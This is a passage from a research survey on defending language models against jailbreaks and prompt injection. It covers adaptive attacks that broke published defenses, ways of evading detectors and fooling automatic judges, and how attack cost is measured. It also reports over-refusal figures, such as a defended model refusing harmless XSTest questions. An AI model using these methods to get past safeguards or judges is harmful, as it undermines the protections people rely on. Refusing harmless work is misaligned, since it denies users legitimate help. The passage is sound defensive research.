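At $K = 0.02$ the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1. At $K = 2$ the bound is 1, which any two probabilities satisfy, and a divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to $K = 2$ after 200 tokens. The result also helps only if the teacher would turn back. A low training loss does not ensure a small $K$, because the actual loss leaves out some answers and averages over tokens.

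The table gives success rates on JailbreakBench in the new tests.

| Model and defense | PAIR | Diffusion | Best-of-N | Direct | Any of five attacks | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 92% | 98% | 99% | 29% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 35% | 11% | 1% | 1% | 44% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 3% | 11% | 0% | 1% | 14% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT then ASD | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 35% |
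| Llama-3-8B, none | 70% | 99% | 100% | 37% | 100% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B, LAT | 56% | 92% | 0% | 4% | 96% | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 48% | 92% | 59% | 14% | 98% | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 38% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 47% | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B, ASD | 0% | 0% | 3% | 5% | 8% | 44% |

GCG, the fifth attack, succeeded on at most 11% of behaviors against any defended model. The XSTest figures are not comparable with other papers' figures because the graders differ. Undefended Llama-3-8B scored 66% in Hu and colleagues' test, 80% here and 98% in Dékány and colleagues' test.

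ASD had an advantage in this comparison because its training included GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and diffusion prompts, though for different requests from those in the test. DAT trained only on diffusion prompts and embedding attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also chose the Llama version that did best on the test, which came from the seventh round of training. The attacks succeeded on 14% of behaviors after nine rounds and 16% after ten.

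The evidence is mixed on whether the models learned to refuse partway through a response. On Qwen, ASD refused more often than DAT at every length of prefilled opening. On Llama, both complied in 9% of cases after eight prefilled tokens, but DAT explicitly refused in 16% and ASD in 6%.

Over-refusal is the main objection to ASD. The Qwen model answered only 31% of XSTest, and it refused 68% of the questions in which a word such as "kill" has a second, harmless meaning. It also called ending a Python process inappropriate and then explained how to do it. The loss on harmless prompts limits this over-refusal. After one round of training, the Llama model answered 76% of XSTest with this loss and 0% without it.

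A model can easily reach a low attack success rate if it also refuses most harmless requests. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the teacher's refusals by ordinary fine-tuning. After three rounds, the five attacks together succeeded on only 2% of behaviors, but the model answered only 3.6% of the harmless XSTest requests.

ASD also loses some of the efficiency of embedding attacks, because it returns to training on real text prompts and has to find new ones as the model changes. Finding them takes about 228,000 attack attempts per round.

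## Retesting with attackers that adapt to the defense

A published attack success rate depends on how hard the testers tried. For example, Akhondzadeh and colleagues' stronger version of PAIR raised the success rate against the DAT-trained Qwen model from 0% to 35%. Researchers working on image defenses had run into this problem many times and developed rules for dealing with it, but most early papers on language models did not follow those rules.

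### Adaptive tests on images

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that hardly any paper on an image defense in 2017 tested the defense with an attack designed for it. About a third did so in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether better testing had produced better defenses, they attacked 13 defenses published at leading machine-learning conferences. Every defense did substantially worse than its designers had reported, and most added no robustness.

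Many of the original tests had failed because they reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without adapting it to the new one. Others maximized a loss that did not measure whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect optimizer could end up with an image that the network still labeled correctly. Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques, mostly plain gradient descent with a better loss, often aimed at the one or two components that a complicated defense depended on. When a defense deliberately scrambled the gradient, they could switch to attacks that use only the network's outputs.

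No single attack would have beaten all 13 defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Automated attacks are still useful as a minimum test. AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses, came out the same year and made it much easier to compare networks with usable gradients.

A careless test can still make a weak defense look strong. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini describes a defense from a top security conference that labeled 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and seemed to do even better under attack. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's steps by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%. He says he can check an image defense in two days, but doubts that anyone knows how to do the same for a language model.

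### Early tests on language models

In October 2023, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues warned in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that the field was about to repeat the history of image defenses. Their example was erase-and-check, the certified detector that Kumar and colleagues had published a month earlier.

The proof assumes that the prompt contains a request that the filter recognizes as harmful. In less than a day, Schwinn and colleagues tried two attacks that avoid this assumption. They first left out the request and tried to elicit the harmful answer with the suffix alone, but this was difficult with GCG. Then they made the wording of a request vague enough to look harmless and optimized a suffix toward the original harmful answer. The filter flagged neither the request nor the suffix, and the model started to comply.

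Schwinn and colleagues say that the result breaks the certified claim. Strictly speaking, the theorem is still true, because it never covered requests that the filter misses. The evidence is also thin, since it is a single example produced before the defense's code was public, and they do not consider it a complete evaluation.

They also listed what a test should specify: the system prompt, which parts of the input the attacker may change, the permitted kinds of input (such as images), the number of tokens, the definition of success, and whether the attacker can alter embeddings directly. Each restriction on the attacker makes the defense more likely to fail once someone lifts that restriction. For image classifiers, specifying a perturbation limit and white-box access had settled most of these choices.

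### The 2025 retest

Two years later, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025, then USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues judged that adaptive testing of language-model defenses was worse than testing in the image field had been a decade earlier. They retested 12 defenses. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Nasr and colleagues chose the attack for each defense and did not try to minimize computation. In one method, a language model proposes prompts, receives the defended system's responses, and learns from its successes through reinforcement learning. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each request. In another, a search program uses a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier prompts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Both methods send ordinary text to the system, although some tests also gave the attacker output probabilities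 or the detector's score. Only one defense, RPO, also faced a gradient attack.

| Defense | Aimed at | Approach | Attack success in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Jailbreaks | Training | 100% |
| RPO | Jailbreaks | Optimized protective text | 96% to 98% |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | Training | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Prompt injection | Detector | 90% or more |
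| PIGuard | Prompt injection | Detector | 71% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Marking or repeating trusted text | 95% or more |
| MELON | Prompt injection | Comparing two runs of the model | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Hidden test task | Every case |

The four detectors and the training methods clearly resemble image defenses. Like adversarial training, RPO optimizes against attacks, but it puts the result in the prompt and doesn't change the model. The other four defenses depend on instructions or on secrets kept from the attacker, and have no close counterpart among image defenses.

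Only circuit breakers and RPO address jailbreaks. The other ten defenses address prompt injection, which is harder to detect. A hidden instruction to delete a file or forward a message can look legitimate, while instructions for making a nerve agent are suspicious in nearly any context. The detector results are therefore only indirect evidence about classifiers such as Anthropic's.

The retest also provides little evidence about adversarial training in the strict sense. Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defenses that train on existing attacks, although circuit breakers don't use existing attacks. The 12 defenses tested included no methods that compute new attacks during training, such as R2D2, CAT and MixAT. They also did not include paraphrasing, SmoothLLM or perplexity filters.

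A second test of circuit breakers had a similar result. In the original test, attacks on the embeddings succeeded at most 16% of the time. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to that attack and reached a 100% success rate on both released models. The same paper reports that Bailey and colleagues got past several defenses based on a model's activations by searching for harmful answers whose activations resemble those of harmless ones. The probes that now guard some commercial models may be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

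The retest's most useful comparison may be the one without any defense. The standard fixed attack of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, while the search succeeded in 75% of cases. Testing a defense on this model with the fixed attack would therefore have produced a perfect score that the defense did nothing to cause.

The high success rates also depend partly on the model. With the various defenses added, the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases against GPT-5 Mini, compared with 71% to 99% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would close the gap, but they did not test this. PIGuard was the most resistant detector, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

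More than 500 people also took part in a prompt-injection contest with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in every one of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them could work on a scenario that the program attempted once. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Most individual submissions failed, and against MELON, for example, at most 2.4% worked on any model.

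Some newer papers include a learning attacker from the start. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests a method meant to keep a model's activations the same whether or not a request comes with a jailbreak. On an undefended GPT-OSS-20B, fixed jailbreaks succeeded 12% of the time, and an attacker trained against that model succeeded 94% of the time. After consistency training, a new attacker trained against the defended model succeeded 1% of the time. On two smaller models, the trained attackers' success rate fell from 100% to 0% and 14%.

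Testing with an adaptive attacker gives much better evidence than a static test, but an attacker that learns by trial and error needs some early success to learn from. Against Data Sentinel, Nasr and colleagues' attacker made almost no progress until it found a few prompts that partly worked, then improved quickly. An attack success rate near zero may therefore mean that the defense is strong, or that the attacker never found such prompts.

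### Why a failed attack proves less on text

When any automated text attack fails against a defended language model, the defense may not be the reason, because the standard attacks often fail even on undefended models. On images, a white-box attack breaks practically any undefended network, so when it fails against a defended one, the defense is probably responsible.

As a made-up example, suppose that 90 of 100 new defenses are weak and 10 are strong. An attack that breaks 99% of the weak ones leaves about one of them alongside the 10 strong ones, so about 8% of the survivors are weak. An attack that breaks only half of the weak ones leaves 45, so about 82% of the survivors are weak. Surviving an unreliable attack is therefore poor evidence that a defense is strong.

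Image researchers could also check whether an attack was working properly. It should do better with more steps, and it should always succeed with no limit on the perturbation, since the attacker could swap in a different picture. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that the second check does not carry over to language models. Text attacks usually have no such limit, yet they still fail on some models unless people put considerable work into them.

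Attacking the embeddings restores much of the lost reliability. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues used this attack to make Llama-2-7B-Chat begin a compliant answer to every AdvBench request, after an average of only 8.8 passes through the model. Users of a hosted chat service cannot enter embeddings, but the attack is a realistic threat to models that anyone can download.

AI systems are also starting to do the attacker's research. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can break published image defenses on their own, which Tramèr and colleagues had considered impossible to automate. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented and tested new token-search methods. The best one succeeded in 100% of prompt-injection tests on a 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, while the best earlier method reached 82% even after automatic tuning. The gain is larger than the earlier comparisons of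 GCG's successors suggested was likely, although most of it came from combining and tuning known methods. The paper proposes that every new defense should at least be tested against this kind of automated search.

### Measuring the cost of an attack

Nasr and colleagues place no limit on the attacker's computation and argue that a defense is not secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. In 2023, Jain and colleagues had instead proposed gray-box tests with a limited computation budget.

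The retest suggests that keeping a defense secret helps modestly. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defense and 95% with full knowledge. But Google's Model Armor is proprietary, and the search still beat it 90% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hiding a detector's parameters did not help much when the attacker could query it and see its scores.

The computation an attack requires is also an unstable basis for security. Jain and colleagues mentioned DiffPure as an image defense that nobody had broken, possibly only because attacking it took too much computation. A year later, Kassis and colleagues found a much more effective attack.

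Still, real attackers have budgets, and a success rate alone hides large differences. If one model complies at once and another only on the tenth attempt, both count as broken. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore plot the share of requests broken against the computation spent. They estimate the cost of one pass through a model with $N$ parameters as

$$C \approx 2NL$$

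operations for a text of $L$ tokens, and add up every pass that the attack requires, including those through helper models. A model's score is the average computation at which an attack first breaks half of the requests:

$$C_{@0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\left\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge 0.5\right\}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of attack steps, $\bar{C}(\lambda)$ is the average computation up to that step, and $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of requests for which the attack has succeeded by then. The table compares GCG with JailBroken, an attack that tries a series of handwritten templates, on three sizes of Qwen2.5. Computation is in trillions of operations.

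| Model size | GCG: computation to break half | GCG: broken in ten steps | Templates: computation to break half | Templates: broken in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 23 | 94% |

GCG needs 20 times as much computation against the largest model as against the smallest, while templates need less than three times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects against attacks that need a lot of computation but hardly against those that need little. However, much of the increase for GCG comes from running a larger model, which takes about 15 times as much computation per step. The model's owner faces the same increase for every answer.

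The method reveals effects that a single attack would miss. Reinforcement learning for safety lowered PAIR's success rate on Qwen3-4B from 98% to 75%, but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the training used attacks in natural language. R2D2 showed the opposite pattern, as it was trained on GCG and stayed vulnerable to PAIR.

All of these attacks used very little compute. GCG ran for at most ten steps, compared with 500 in the original attack, and a run over 200 requests took three to ten hours on one graphics processor, or at most three minutes per request. The measure also ignores the human work that went into the templates. Most importantly, the study included no attacks adapted to a defense. A tester who runs the wrong attack, as in the 2023 tests of perplexity filters, can greatly overestimate the compute needed to break a defense, so a compute-based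 standard needs adaptive attacks as much as the older standard did.

### Errors by automatic judges

Even a well-designed attack gives a misleading result if the method of judging its success is unreliable. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the answers three ways: with a list of refusal phrases, a small trained classifier, and a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. The table gives averages over the three models for some of the attacks.

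| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| PAIR | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| GCG | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| DeepInception | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under the first two methods and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna answers selected for the classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such answers contain neither a refusal phrase nor harmful information. None of the three methods is consistently the strictest, and the study has no human labels to show which is most accurate.

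The number of attempts also matters, as it did in the tests of DiffPure. Nguyen and colleagues sent each request to Llama-2-7B 100 times without any jailbreak. Every request counted as broken when they checked for refusal phrases, and half did when a language model judged the responses. Repetition may therefore explain part of the success of an attack that makes many attempts.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four widely used judges with human labels for 6,642 answers and finds that, on average, they did only slightly better than guessing. This understates their overall accuracy, because people labeled only answers that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to classify. The finding applies to doubtful cases, but these can make up most of the reported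 successes in a test of a good defense.

These errors most affected Best-of-N, which may try up to 10,000 variants of a prompt. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction and the lowest after it. The correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. Collecting several flagged answers per request also makes it more likely that at least one is harmful. At a precision of 20%, the probability rises from 20% with one flagged answer to $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%, with ten, if the errors are independent. Errors on the same request are probably correlated, so the real gain is smaller.

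Attackers can also exploit the judge deliberately. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) finds that optimized text can substantially inflate a judge's scores, and that a judge's resistance depends heavily on its instructions and underlying model. Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker sometimes learned to raise its score without breaking the defense, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand, which few of the other studies did. Defenses may also cause judging errors, since a model with circuit breakers can produce incoherent text of a kind that judges rarely evaluate.

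### Narrower goals

Some researchers would rather study a different question than keep improving the judge. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work could pass without meaningful progress, because the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Companies also update their models without notice and patch reported attacks, so researchers can't repeat an old test on the same system. For image classifiers, the $\ell_p$ limit on perturbations at least let researchers compare defenses.

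Schwinn and colleagues propose something similar for text, with tests that cover one type of harm at a time, use open models, and report results on public leaderboards. HarmBench, by contrast, counts requests to reproduce copyrighted text together with requests about weapons. Some developers never trained their models to refuse the copyright requests, so the combined score mixes a developer's choice of rules with the model's ability to follow them under attack.

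*Claudini* offers some support for narrow goals, at least in research on attacks. Its agents developed their best general method on the task of making a model output ten randomly chosen tokens, which involves no harmful content. Anyone can check the result exactly, without a judge, and the method still worked in realistic prompt-injection tests. Defenders don't have a comparable task yet, because a model that never outputs the chosen tokens may still help with a harmful request using different words.

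A problem with a measurable goal can still be hard. Carlini notes that researchers have written some 9,000 papers on adversarial examples, a problem with a precise definition and a reliable test, yet the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose steadily at first and then leveled off. He advises researchers to look for problems they can solve without also solving adversarial examples.

When testing defenses against prompt injection, Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which an AI agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. They did so because hidden instructions can't change a plan that is already made, so the attack would fail in most of their scenarios. These systems can do fewer kinds of task, since an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do next. Defenses against jailbreaks can't separate planning from untrusted text in this way, because the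 attacker is the user and the model is supposed to act on the user's text.
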